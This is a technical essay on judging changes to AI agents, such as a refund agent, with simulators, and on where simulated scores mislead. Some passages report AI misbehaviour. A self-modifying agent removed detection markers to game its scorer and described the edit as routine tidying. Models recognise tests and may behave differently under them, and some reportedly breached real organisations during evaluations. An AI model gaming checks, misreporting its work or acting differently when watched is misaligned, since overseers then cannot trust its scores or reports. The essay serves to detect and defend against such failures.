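Testing a draft on new simulated requests can show that its earlier score was luck, but not that the simulator is flawed. Suppose simulated customers never object to a partial refund. A draft that offers everyone half their money will score as well on the next thousand requests as on the first thousand, and the search will favour it just as it favours a lucky draft. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case. An analyst has data from randomly assigned treatments and a model that is accurate and well calibrated on that data, and uses separate data to choose a treatment and to evaluate it. Yet the treatment the model recommends achieves nothing in reality, because choosing it moves the analyst to cases where the model is much less accurate.

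In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment and then searches for a good policy inside it. *RENEW* (2026) describes a failure known as model exploitation, in which the search finds transitions that the model gets wrong and uses them to reach high simulated returns that do not carry over to the real environment.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if there are two policies where the one with the higher simulated value has the lower real value. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when policies can vary continuously, unless the model gives every policy the same value or ranks all policies in the order of their real values. The reason is that, for any given policy, some small adjustments raise the simulated value and some raise the real value. Unless these are always the same adjustments, some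 adjustment raises the simulated value while lowering the real one, and a search guided by the simulated value may choose it.

The theorem proves that such a pair of policies exists, but not that an agent will propose the harmful switch. Some learned models are also accurate in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns for a policy trained to swing up a simulated two-link pendulum and found only small differences. The paper attributes this to the policy looking only a short way ahead and planning again after every step. A simulator has neither advantage if it must simulate a whole refund conversation, from the first message to the final payment.

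A related problem arises when an operator checks the simulator on one set of changes and the agent then proposes a different set. Wang and colleagues call this operator shift, where "operator" means the process that generates the changes, not the person who approves them. Their Proposition 3 limits how much the simulator's average error can differ between the two sets:

- |average error on proposed changes − average error on checked changes| ≤ √(V × χ²)

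V is the variance of the error across the checked changes. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the mix of proposed changes differs from the mix of checked ones, and is zero when the two are the same.

Suppose 90% of the checked changes were edits to wording, where the simulated gain was off by 1 point, and 10% were edits to payment rules, where it was off by 8. The average error was 1.7 points. The agent then proposes more edits to payment rules because they raise its score. When these edits make up 60% of its proposals, the average error is 5.2 points. Here V is 4.41 and χ² is 2.78, so the bound on the increase is 3.5 points, equal to the actual increase. If the operator had checked no edits to payment rules, χ² would be infinite and the bound would not limit the increase.

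Wang and colleagues tested the effect in three simulated environments by moving the proposed changes away from the checked ones. The average error in the gain was 0.26 higher under a strong shift than under a weak one, in the environments' own units, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.38. This supports the direction of the effect but does not test the formula, because they chose the strength of the shift and did not measure χ². They also plot the simulator's overall accuracy at ranking policies, which stays level because they calculated it only once, without any shift.

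When an agent has exploited a flaw in the simulator, it still does better on fresh simulated requests, but not on real ones or in a second simulator built differently. Reading the runs where the changed agent succeeds and the original fails can also help. If most of those successes depend on the same odd customer behaviour, such as accepting half a refund without complaint, the operator should look for that behaviour in real logs before trusting the score.

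### Customers who learn the new rule

A simulator could reproduce today's customers perfectly and still pass a bad change, because customers may behave differently once the change is deployed (deployment response). *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of this kind of feedback for predictive models. It defines a prediction as performative if the prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

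The theory centers on a distribution map, which assigns to each model the distribution of cases that results from using it. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the cases that result from its own use, and its decoupled risk is its average loss on cases that result from using another model. An operator who replays the incumbent's logged requests through the candidate estimates the candidate's decoupled risk, but the decision whether to adopt the candidate depends on its performative risk.

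Wang and colleagues separate three levels of response. At the direct level, the candidate works in the world that the incumbent created. At the actor level, the environment responds to the candidate. At the strategic level, other agents also adapt their behaviour. The refund candidate's 6-point gain might arise as follows:

| Level | What changes after adoption | Candidate's resolution rate | Gain over the incumbent's 70% |
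|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | 79% | 9 points |
| Actor | Fewer small claims wait for human review, so staff answer other requests sooner | 80% | 10 points |
| Strategic | Some customers also learn which claims the agent pays without questions | 76% | 6 points |

The last row assumes that new fraudulent claims, which the candidate wrongly pays, grow to 5% of all requests. At 12.5%, the candidate would resolve 70% and the gain would disappear. At any higher share, it would do worse than the current agent. Replaying old logs measures only the first row. A simulator with a realistic review queue can reproduce the second, but the last requires a model of how customers learn.

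A simulator can pass a harmful change if its simulated customers have too little time to adapt to it. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of adaptation in Leduc poker, a small version of the game that researchers use as a test bed. They took changes to a player's policy that looked like improvements and let the opponents adapt. When opponents made a one-step response, 2.5% of the changes turned out to be losses, but after eight steps of adaptation, 51.7% did.

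Another experiment covered 90 decisions, 30 each from Leduc, an even simpler game called Kuhn poker, and a suite of multi-agent games called Melting Pot. Each decision offered several candidates and the option of keeping the incumbent. In 51 of the 90, none of the options that scored best in the low-compute test was among the best after the other players adapted. A candidate that isn't the best can still improve on the incumbent, so these cases were not necessarily reversals. "Deployment" in all these experiments was also a simulation, one that used more compute and let other players adapt. The results show that adaptation can overturn a test result, but not how often it would do so at a refund desk.

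Ignoring the response can also make an operator reject a good change. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecaster chooses how much weight to give a feature, and the feature becomes more predictive as its weight increases. If the feature's initial effect and the strength of the feedback are both 0.2, the forecaster can settle on a weight of 0.25, with an average squared error of 0.188. On the data this produces, a weight of 0.33 looks worse, with an error of 0.194. In use, however, the data would change with the new weight, and the error would fall to 0.183.

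A weight of 0.25 is performatively stable in this example because no other weight does better on the data that using 0.25 produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches such a point if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to a broad class of learning algorithms, without restricting how the data change in response to the model. A stable version may not be the best one. If every proposal fails when the operator tests it by replaying the incumbent's logs, the incumbent may be the best version only for customers whose behavior it has shaped.

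In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) applies the theory to agents that modify themselves, since their updates also change the distribution on which they are judged. He points out that with this feedback, a theorem that assumes a fixed environment loses its guarantee, but the agent will not necessarily get worse. The feedback is harder to measure for such agents. Perdomo and colleagues compare the change in the data with the distance between two sets of model parameters, but an edit to a refund rule has no obvious size. One added sentence could leave customers indifferent or attract organised fraud. Sengupta's method estimates the effect of such edits from rewards in deployment.

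Deployment response usually appears gradually. The candidate starts close to its forecast and moves away from it as customers learn, whereas a candidate that the simulator overrated falls short from the first day. The operator can confirm the diagnosis by rerunning the candidate on old requests. If it still does well on those but badly on recent ones, the requests have changed rather than the agent.

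### Costs that the simulator leaves out

A simulated score leaves out harm to anything the simulator does not represent. Suppose the new refund rule no longer requires customers to return the item, and the simulator includes orders and payments but no warehouse. If the candidate resolves 800 small claims a month and each customer keeps an item worth $15, the company loses $12,000 worth of goods a month, but the simulated gain is the same as if every item had been returned.

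The full effect of a change is its effect through variables in the simulator plus its effect through everything else. The simulated gain estimates the first part and treats the second as zero. Running more rollouts does not correct this error, and several simulators with the same omission will produce similar results. Matching the runs does not correct it either, because the two versions differ in how they handle returned goods, which the simulator leaves out.

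Repeated self-modification can make the problem worse, because any draft that sacrifices something unmeasured for a higher score has an advantage. In their paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues warn that the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next if benchmarks do not fully capture properties such as safety and robustness.

Their own experiments contain milder examples. One improvement the system discovered was to make several attempts at a task and have another model pick the best. The score was the share of tasks solved, so only a time limit discouraged extra attempts. A company that pays for every call to a language model might not consider that change an improvement. In another run, the system evolved an agent mainly on Python tasks. Compared with an agent evolved on several languages, it did slightly better on Python and worse on the other languages,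 though it still clearly beat the starting agent. An operator who looked only at the Python score would have preferred the agent evolved mainly on Python, even if most users wrote C++.

Variables missing from the simulator can also hide a change's benefits. Suppose a draft asks customers for a photograph of damaged goods, which lets the company recover money from its suppliers. A few customers give up at this step. The simulator doesn't model suppliers, so it counts the customers who give up but not the money recovered. The draft therefore scores slightly worse than the current version, and the operator rejects a change that would have paid for itself.

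A warning sign is a candidate that drops a step without lowering its score. Someone probably had a reason for asking customers to return the item, and if the agent scores equally well without this step, the simulator may not include that reason. The operator can check by writing a deliberately wasteful version, such as one that tells every customer to keep the goods. If its score does not fall, the simulator does not account for the loss. Once a change is in use, the resolution rate may match the forecast while the damage appears in figures left out of the score, such as stock levels or complaints to another department.

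### Satisfying the scorer and recognising a test

A candidate can also earn a high score without doing the task, as the Darwin Gödel Machine agent did when it removed the markers for detecting invented tool calls. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, and report that it was more frequent when the agent could see the scoring functions while modifying itself. This agent could not see them, so hiding the scorer helped but did not prevent the problem. Tests that the agent itself writes offer even less protection.

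A comment in the new code described the edit as a switch from text markers to a structured record format, so a hurried reviewer might have approved it as routine tidying. The score does not show whether the model meant to avoid detection, but the approver does not need to know, because the pass is unfounded either way. Adopting the highest-scoring version would have meant choosing this agent over the one that actually reduced the fault.

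If the scorer read only the conversation, a refund agent could similarly learn to tell customers that their money is on its way without issuing a payment. This differs from a case where the simulator leaves out a downside of the change, because here the task itself remains undone. A mismatch between the score and a record that the candidate cannot influence, such as the payment system's ledger, is a sign of this problem. A sudden jump to a near-perfect score also deserves a closer look, especially if the change concerns logs, output formats or the wording of final messages.

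The score may also be misleading because the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. The ability to tell tests from real use is called evaluation awareness. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports values from 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed model families tested, so later models may do better. It cites a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues that reported values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents doing tasks with tools. The two studies used different conversations and questions, so comparing their figures does not show how much models improved between 2025 and 2026.

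These results show that models can recognise many tests when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or how the answer affects their behaviour. Other work that Li and colleagues review suggests that recognition can matter. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, observed Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in one set of tests. Other researchers changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by altering internal signals associated with test awareness. A model may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the simulation has real consequences.

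A model that recognizes when it is being tested distorts the comparison if only the candidate's rule leaves room for carelessness. Suppose the candidate's rule lets the agent decide when a small claim needs checking, while the incumbent must send every claim to a human. A model that checks diligently whenever it suspects a test will make the candidate look safer than it is but will hardly change the incumbent's score.

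A model that recognises the test may treat simulated requests differently from real ones. The operator can look for this by comparing how often the candidate checks small claims in the simulator with how often it does so on similar real requests. A large difference means that the simulated rate is unreliable, though it does not prove that the model recognised the test, since real customers may differ in ways the operator has missed. Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested is a weaker check. Li and colleagues treat such remarks as a lower bound on awareness and note that models which do not reason in writing make them in under 1% of cases, so their absence is poor evidence that the model mistook the test for real use.

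## Choosing the simulated environment and measuring its distance from real tasks

Some kinds of simulator are more likely than others to pass a bad change. A refund conversation involves program code, stored records and a person, and the operator can choose a separate stand-in for each.

### What each kind of simulator reproduces

| Simulator | What it reproduces | What it omits | Changes it can test |
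|---|---|---|---|
| Executable sandbox: the real tools, or copies of them, running on test data | Tool responses, error messages, payment limits, stored records | People, outside companies, heavy traffic | Code, tool calls, the order of steps, compliance with fixed rules |
| Replayed sessions: logs of past requests | Real requests in customers' own words, until the candidate acts differently | Everything after that point | Single decisions with a known right answer, such as sorting requests by type |
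| Language model playing a customer or a tool | A plausible reply to anything the agent does | Much of people's vagueness and impatience, exact record-keeping | How the agent conducts a conversation, if someone has checked the replies against real ones |
| Learned world model: a model trained on recorded steps to predict the next one | Regularities in the recorded data | Situations missing from the data | Changes that keep the agent in familiar situations |

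A sandbox runs the payment tool itself, so the tool's responses don't have to be guessed. The sandbox's errors come from its set-up, such as an outdated copy of the refund policy or test orders that are all less than a month old. A sandbox must also have no route to live systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported.

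Replayed sessions come from real customers, but once the candidate departs from the log, there is no record of how the customer would have responded. Suppose the incumbent asked a customer for a photograph of a broken lamp, and the candidate pays at once. The log contains the customer's answer to the request, but not what the customer would have done after being paid. If the candidate has a 10% chance of departing from the log at each turn, only 43% of eight-turn sessions remain usable to the end. In those sessions the two versions did the same thing, so the comparison shows neither a gain nor a loss. The operator can therefore learn from replay where and how often a change alters the agent's behavior, but not whether it helps, unless someone can check the decision independently, for example by seeing whether a claim later turned out to be fraudulent.

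Learned world models can respond to new actions, but they are most reliable close to their training data. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) surveys simulators that work in text. Models trained on recorded steps predict the next state almost perfectly in text games with fixed rules, but markedly less well in a simulated online shop. The survey also describes how simulated responses drift away from any real environment once an agent reaches states that were not in the simulator's training data. A candidate agent is more exposed to this drift than the incumbent whose sessions supplied the data.

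Li, Wang and colleagues favour program code where the rules are fixed, and language models where behaviour is open-ended. For the refund agent, this means running the real payment code on a dummy database and using a language model only to simulate the customer. The operator then has to check how closely the simulated customer resembles real ones. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) find that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well established, but that few studies examine how closely it resembles the real setting.

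### Language models in place of tools

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can stand in for tools. Each of its 400 test items, which came from 167 small software environments, gave the model the stored records, a tool call and the tool's code. The model had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the records. The researchers compared each prediction with the result of running the code.

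All seven models predicted the records correctly in 99% to 100% of cases when the call changed nothing, but they got all the records right in only 10% to 23% of cases when it changed something. With one change the figure was 36% to 72%, and with five changes it was at most 4%. Accuracy did not fall steadily with the number of changes, because some calls with many changes repeated one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. A refund is closer to the difficult cases because it might alter the order's status, the payment record, the stock count, the customer's history and the day's total, each in a different way.

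The models often left out side effects, especially new records such as a log entry for returned equipment. They could not predict values that exist only once the code runs, such as the exact time of a change. Four models rejected valid wildlife sightings based on invented rules, three of them because they considered correct latitudes invalid. One model reported that a task was already complete, although the records it was given listed the task as in progress. The same model also added an analysis of a second company's shares when the call specified only one company.

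The most troublesome failure for an approver is a correct reply with incorrect records. For four of the seven models, at least half of the failures on calls with three or more changes had a reply that exactly matched the real one. For example, a simulated payment tool could correctly confirm a refund without adding it to the day's total. The transcript would look normal, but later requests would use the wrong total.

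The test scores models strictly, counting a slightly wrong timestamp as a failure even if nothing depends on it. About a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes involved such values. But the test was also easier than real simulation, because Liu and colleagues supplied the correct records before every call, so errors could not carry over to the next. The main results come from models with their reasoning mode switched off. Turning it on made little difference. Four of the models then predicted 39% to 43.5% of all 400 items correctly, compared with 32.5% to 42.3% for the seven models without it. Every model had the tool's code, and an operator who has that code can avoid these errors by running it.

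Sometimes the operator cannot run the real tool freely, because it belongs to another company or acts on personal accounts. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, had a language model write programs that imitate such tools. They first sent the real tools valid and deliberately invalid calls, and the model inferred the rules from the recorded responses. To check the imitations, they repeated 50 recorded calls to the 14 tools of Lark, a workplace service for messages and calendars. Half of the original calls had succeeded and half had failed. Before repeating each call, they rebuilt the records as they had stood at the time, so that an imitation could not fail merely because a user or a calendar was missing.

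The imitations based on recorded calls matched the real tools on success or failure in 47 of the 50 cases (94%), while those written from the documentation alone matched in 29 (58%). The direction of the errors also matters when deciding whether to approve a change, because an imitation that rejects valid calls understates the agent's performance, while one that accepts invalid calls overstates it. The imitations based on recorded calls accepted 1 of the 25 invalid calls, and those based on documentation accepted 8.

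An agreement rate of 94% from 50 calls has a 95% interval of about 84% to 98%. Even at 94%, a task with ten calls has only a 54% chance of finishing without a disagreement, if errors are independent. Wang, Niu and colleagues compared the success and wording of responses but not the records that each call left behind, which is where the models in *EnvSimBench* did worst. Their method still looks like the best option for a tool that the operator can call but not copy, if the operator also compares the records.

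### Language models in place of customers

Customers, unlike software tools, have no code to run, so τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has a language model play people who want to change a flight or return a purchase. The agent works with executable tools and a test database. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people recruited online in the United States. The participants acted out the same 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, all with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers then compared them with 31 language models in the same role.

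The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. The simulated customers were more polite and more forthcoming. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its turns were three words or shorter, compared with 29.0% for people. When the task was to return an air purifier, GPT-4o gave its details in full sentences and finished in three turns. A person with the same task took eight turns and gave information only when asked.

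In contrast, the agent did worse with four models that their developers had trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following their role instructions, not to greater realism. An operator who picked a simulator just because it gave low scores could therefore end up with one that follows its instructions poorly.

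To summarise the differences, the researchers built a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores:

- four for behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how the customer handles uncertainty and questions, and reactions to errors
- one for how closely the agent's success rates match those with people, across five levels of task difficulty
- one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings

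Each behavioural score averages several measures. For a measure where the simulator's value is M and the human value is H, the score is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H). GPT-4o's politeness rate scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall. Comparing the groups of participants with each other gave 92.7, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100.

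An operator should look at the index's components before the index itself. GPT-4o's index of 71.2 was lower than DeepSeek-V3.1's, but it gave success rates slightly closer to the human ones, with an average error of 9.6 points against 11.9. That difference is small compared with the variation between groups of participants, but it shows that the most human-like customer overall need not give the most accurate success rate. More capable models were reliably better customers only among the GPT models.

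Language models also tended to rate the agent too highly when they filled in the customer's questionnaire. GPT-5.1 overrated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%, but slightly underrated whether it had completed the task. When every version gets high ratings, a better candidate is hard to detect, so an acceptance rule based on simulated satisfaction may miss real improvements as well as overrate both versions.

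The benchmark's automatic scorer, which checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, often disagreed with the participants. When a conversation failed this check, participants still judged it successful 70.6% of the time, and when one passed, they judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful a third of the time. Neither standard is enough alone, because a customer may be happy with a refund that broke company policy, and the database check gives the same mark to a completed task and a correct refusal. Some of the disagreement may come from known faults in the benchmark's tasks. The operator needs one definition of a resolved request, applied in the same way to simulated and real conversations.

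Telling the simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, and show uncertainty and frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of turns in which it expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the match with human success rates worsened. The trial was small and tested only one prompt, so better prompts may exist, but an operator who writes one should measure its effect.

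All the study's participants dealt with one agent, so it measures errors in success rates, not in the gains that matter for approving a change. It therefore cannot show whether those errors would cancel when two versions are compared. The behavioural differences between simulated and real customers suggest when the errors would not cancel. Suppose a candidate saves time by no longer asking for a missing order number. Simulated customers who volunteer the number will make this change look harmless, but real customers who don't will get stuck. The same simulator might be adequate for testing a change to how the agent looks up delivery dates, since the customer's behaviour has little effect on that.

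The participants were also paid to play a part, and someone who has really lost $80 may be more persistent. Both the participants and the tasks came from a narrow range. For an operator, 63.6% is a better estimate of the success rate with real customers than 77.8%, but the real rate may still differ.

### Why useful training does not show that a simulator can judge

Several projects have trained agents successfully on simulated feedback, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the simulators are accurate. In one version of Simia, which Li, Wang and colleagues describe in their survey, a language model plays the user, the agent and the environment, and expands a few example sessions into a large set of training data. In another, the model supplies tool responses and rewards while the agent practises. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, agents trained in the simulated environment did better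 than agents trained in the real one. UI-Simulator similarly uses a language model to generate the screens of websites and phone apps.

In results of this kind, the evidence of improvement comes from a separate test after training, so the simulator's own scores could have been wrong throughout as long as the practice taught something useful. When an operator uses a simulator to approve a change, the simulator's score is itself the evidence, and no later test catches an error in it before the change takes effect.

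Simulated sessions can also be useful for training even when they are too unrealistic for deciding whether to approve a change. An agent trains on thousands of sessions and can learn useful habits even if many of them are unrealistic. For example, practising with simulated customers may teach it to look up an order before answering, which helps with real customers too. But if none of the simulated customers is dishonest, those sessions can't test whether a looser refund rule would be abused.

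The survey suggests that simulated training did well on OfficeBench because its feedback was more consistent than the noisy real environment's. But removing that noise may hide differences that an approver needs to see. An approver should prefer a candidate that copes with late tool responses over one that breaks down, but the two will look equally good in a simulator where every tool responds at once.

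Liu and colleagues trained a simulator that was useful despite being inaccurate. Their small model predicted the records correctly in 45.3% of test items, slightly better than any of the seven larger models without reasoning. When they used it to help generate training environments, 204 environments passed the pipeline's quality check, compared with 191 for the much larger models it replaced. They acknowledge that this check is partly circular, because the small model's training data resembled the environments it was helping to select. Even without that problem, a higher yield of training environments would be weak evidence that the model could distinguish a good refund rule from a bad one.

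### When the simulated mix of tasks is wrong

A simulator can be accurate on every type of request and still lead to the wrong verdict if it contains the types in the wrong proportions. Suppose the agent proposes a shorter refund procedure that raises its score by 4 points on routine requests and lowers it by 6 on unusual ones, such as orders split across two parcels. The operator wrote the simulated requests from the company's help pages, which mostly cover routine cases, so 80% of the simulated requests are routine, compared with 50% in real use. The new procedure therefore raises the average score by 2 points in simulation but would lower it by 1 point in real use.

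| | Routine | Unusual | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on this type, simulated and real | +4 | −6 | |
| Share in the simulator | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = +2.0 |
| Share in real use | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1.0 |

The overall gain changes sign when routine requests make up 60% of the total, even though the simulator measured both gains correctly. If the gain has the same sign on every type of request, the proportions can't reverse it, so operators should look at the gains by type before worrying about the exact proportions.

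If the operator knows the real shares from the logs, reweighting corrects the result. Each simulated request counts according to:

- weight = share of its type in real use / share of its type in the simulator

Routine requests get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and unusual ones get 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted gain is 0.8 × 0.625 × 4 − 0.2 × 2.5 × 6 = −1.0, which matches real use. The operator does not have to rerun anything, but the estimate becomes less precise because it relies heavily on a few unusual requests. If results vary equally within both types, reweighting 400 requests in the original proportions gives only as much precision as 256 requests in the right proportions. When the operator knows the real shares in advance, it is better to simulate 200 of each type.

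Reweighting assumes that the simulated gain within each type is right, so each type must be narrow enough that its requests are alike. If "unusual" covers both split parcels and gifts, and the simulator has only split parcels, reweighting will correct the share of unusual requests, but the gain for that type will still be measured only on split parcels. How customers behave can matter as much as what they ask for. An operator testing a change to the agent's questions should also compare the share of simulated and real customers who give their order number in the first message.

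Weighting can't correct for a request type that is missing from the simulator, because the formula then divides by zero. Suppose real requests are 70% routine, 20% unusual and 10% disputes that the customer has already taken to a bank, and the simulator contains no disputes. The candidate's 4-point gain on routine requests and 6-point loss on unusual ones contribute 0.7 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = +1.6 points. The total is positive only if the candidate loses less than 16 points on disputes, and runs in this simulator can't show whether it does. If the incumbent resolves 60% of disputes, the candidate could lose as many as 60 points on them, which would bring the total down to −4.4.

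The operator can add realistic disputes to the simulator or keep the candidate away from them. If the software reliably recognises disputes and continues to send them all to the incumbent's procedure, the gain on disputes is zero and the +1.6 still holds. To find request types that the simulator lacks, the operator can try to match a random sample of recent real requests to the simulated types. The share of requests that match no type estimates how much of the work the simulator does not cover. This method will not reveal requests that customers start making only after the change.

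### Measuring the gap

The operator can measure how far a simulator is from real use by comparing the two in stages, each of which catches errors the others can miss.

The operator first matches the simulator's starting states to those of real sessions. This means taking a random sample of real sessions, say 200, and rebuilding the starting state of each: the order, earlier refunds, the day's payment total, the date and the version of the policy in force. As in the Lark check, this prevents a missing record from looking like a fault in the simulator's behaviour. Sessions that the operator cannot rebuild should stay in the count as gaps in coverage, because dropping them would bias the sample towards sessions the simulator can reproduce.

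The operator next compares single steps. At each point in a real session, the operator gives the simulator the true history so far and compares its next response with the recorded one. For tools, the operator checks both the reply and the records, and reports results for calls that change something separately from results for lookups. Otherwise, a simulator that handles every lookup but no payments would score 90% on a log in which 90% of calls are lookups.

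Customers have no single correct reply, so simulated replies don't need to match real ones exactly. The operator can compare overall rates, such as how often customers give an order number unprompted, and check whether the simulated reply would lead the agent to take the same next action as the real one. Li, Wang and colleagues describe research behind this second test. A predicted web page can closely match the real page in wording and meaning but lack the one product the agent needs. The agent can also make the right choice from a page whose wording is quite different.

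Since small errors can add up over a session, the operator also measures outcome agreement by running the incumbent through the same 200 requests in the simulator from start to finish. Overall success rates can match even when outcomes on individual requests differ. The incumbent might resolve 140 requests in both settings, but with 30 that succeeded only in the simulator and 30 that succeeded only in reality. Some of this disagreement is chance, since the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Running the simulator twice gives a rough estimate of this chance variation. If the two runs differ on 28% of requests, a 30% disagreement with reality is unsurprising. If they differ on only 5%, the simulator is getting particular requests wrong, and the operator should check which types they are.

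All of this concerns the incumbent, while the decision depends on the gain. To measure agreement on gains, the operator needs changes whose real effects are already known. Suppose the company has made five earlier changes to the refund agent and tests them again in the current simulator:

| Earlier change | Simulated gain | Real gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order before replying | +5 | +4 | 1 |
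| Explains refusals more clearly | +3 | +1 | 2 |
| Asks for a photograph of damage | +4 | +2 | 2 |
| Uses a shorter greeting | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Pays claims under $20 automatically | +8 | −3 | 11 |

The simulator correctly predicted whether performance would improve or worsen for four of the five changes. Of the four changes that appeared to be improvements in simulation, one made performance on real tasks worse. The simulator's average error was 1.5 points on the four changes to procedure and wording, but its error was 11 points on the only change to payment rules. The refund candidate also changes payment rules, so the simulator's accuracy on the other four changes is little help in judging how well it predicts this candidate's effect.

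A short history also leaves the reversal rate uncertain. Even if 20 apparent improvements included no reversals, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate for such changes is below about 14%. Companies usually know the real effects only of changes they adopted, so their records can reveal bad changes that the simulator passed but not good ones that it rejected.

An operator without a useful history can have people play the customers for both versions of the agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison in simulation, then giving people a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking of agents holds. They suggest that this set cover every domain and include easy and hard cases. For the refund candidate, it should consist mainly of small claims, including dishonest ones, because the new rule treats those requests differently.

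## Correcting simulated scores with a few real trials

Real trials can correct a simulator's scores as well as check them. The operator runs the candidate on a small set of tasks in the simulator and in reality, measures the average difference between the two scores, and uses it to correct a much larger set of simulated results. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It suits any problem with a few hard-to-get measurements and many easily produced predictions, such as counting spiral galaxies when people have labelled only some of the images and software has labelled them all.

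### The corrected estimate and its margin of error

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, adapted the method to robots under the name SureSim. It has three steps:

1. Draw tasks at random from the work the agent will face, build a simulated copy of each, and run the agent on every copy.
2. Pick some of these tasks at random and run the agent on them in reality too.
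3. Average the simulated scores and add the average real-minus-simulated difference on the paired tasks, known as the rectifier.

- corrected estimate = mean simulated score + mean of (real score − simulated score) on the paired tasks

If the simulator overstates success by 14 points on average, the first term is 14 points too high and the rectifier averages −14 points. The estimate is therefore unbiased, however large the simulator's average error. Its precision depends on how much the error varies from task to task.

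Suppose the refund candidate passes 90% of 1,000 simulated requests. The operator then runs it twice on each of 50 more requests, once in the simulator and once with the real customer, while an employee watches and can stop a wrong payment.

| | Succeeds in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in the simulator | 38 | 7 |
| Fails in the simulator | 0 | 5 |

The simulator passes 45 of the 50 and reality 38, so the rectifier is −7/50, or −14 points, and the corrected estimate is 76%. The 50 real trials alone also give 76%, but with a wider margin of error. Under a normal approximation, the two variances are:

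- corrected estimate: 0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 50 = 0.0025
- real trials alone: 0.76 × 0.24 / 50 = 0.0036

The 95% margin is about 10 points for the corrected score and 12 points for the real trials alone. The corrected range, 66% to 86%, includes the incumbent's known 70%, so the operator has not yet established a gain. If the same rates held in a larger sample, 143 paired tasks would bring the margin below 6 points and put the whole range above 70%. Real trials alone would require 195 tasks. More simulated runs would barely help, since even an unlimited number would reduce the margin on 50 pairs only from 9.8 points to 9.6.

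The normal approximation is rough when only seven tasks disagree. Badithela and colleagues instead use a method that is valid for any sample size and any scores with known limits. For each possible value of the true mean, they imagine a gambler betting that the scores will be higher or lower than that value. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten. A 90% interval therefore excludes every value for which the gambler reaches that multiple.

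SureSim's main version computes one interval from all the tasks together. A two-stage version computes separate intervals for the simulated mean and the rectifier, then adds the lower ends together and the upper ends together. The recommended split gives the rectifier about nine-tenths of the permitted error. In the refund example, the simulated mean then lies between 87.3% and 92.7% and the rectifier between −23.8 and −4.2 points, so the combined interval runs from 63.5% to 88.5%. The two-stage version is a poor choice here because this interval is slightly wider than the one from real trials alone.

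In the paper's October 2025 version, the pseudocode for this step wrongly subtracts the rectifier's interval. The paper defines the rectifier as real minus simulated and adds it everywhere else. With the refund figures, the pseudocode would return 91.5% to 116.5%. Software that caps this interval at 100% would report that the candidate is far better than the incumbent, even though the data do not establish any gain. The pseudocode also swaps the two shares of the permitted error. An operator should work from the paper's equations and test the code on a small example with a known answer.

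### What the correction assumes

The guarantee requires the paired tasks and the extra simulated tasks to come from the same population. If the operator took the 50 pairs from recent customers but wrote the 1,000 simulated requests from the company's help pages, the rectifier would measure the error on one mix of requests and correct the score on another. The operator must also choose the paired tasks at random, because staff who pick them by hand may avoid awkward customers.

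The robot experiments met the first condition only approximately. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and took most of their extra simulated objects from a digital library. In one test, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The formula lowers the estimate by this difference, giving about 0.78, while the real trials averaged 0.825. If the library objects are harder to handle, 0.78 is wrong for the real objects, and the interval does not account for this error.

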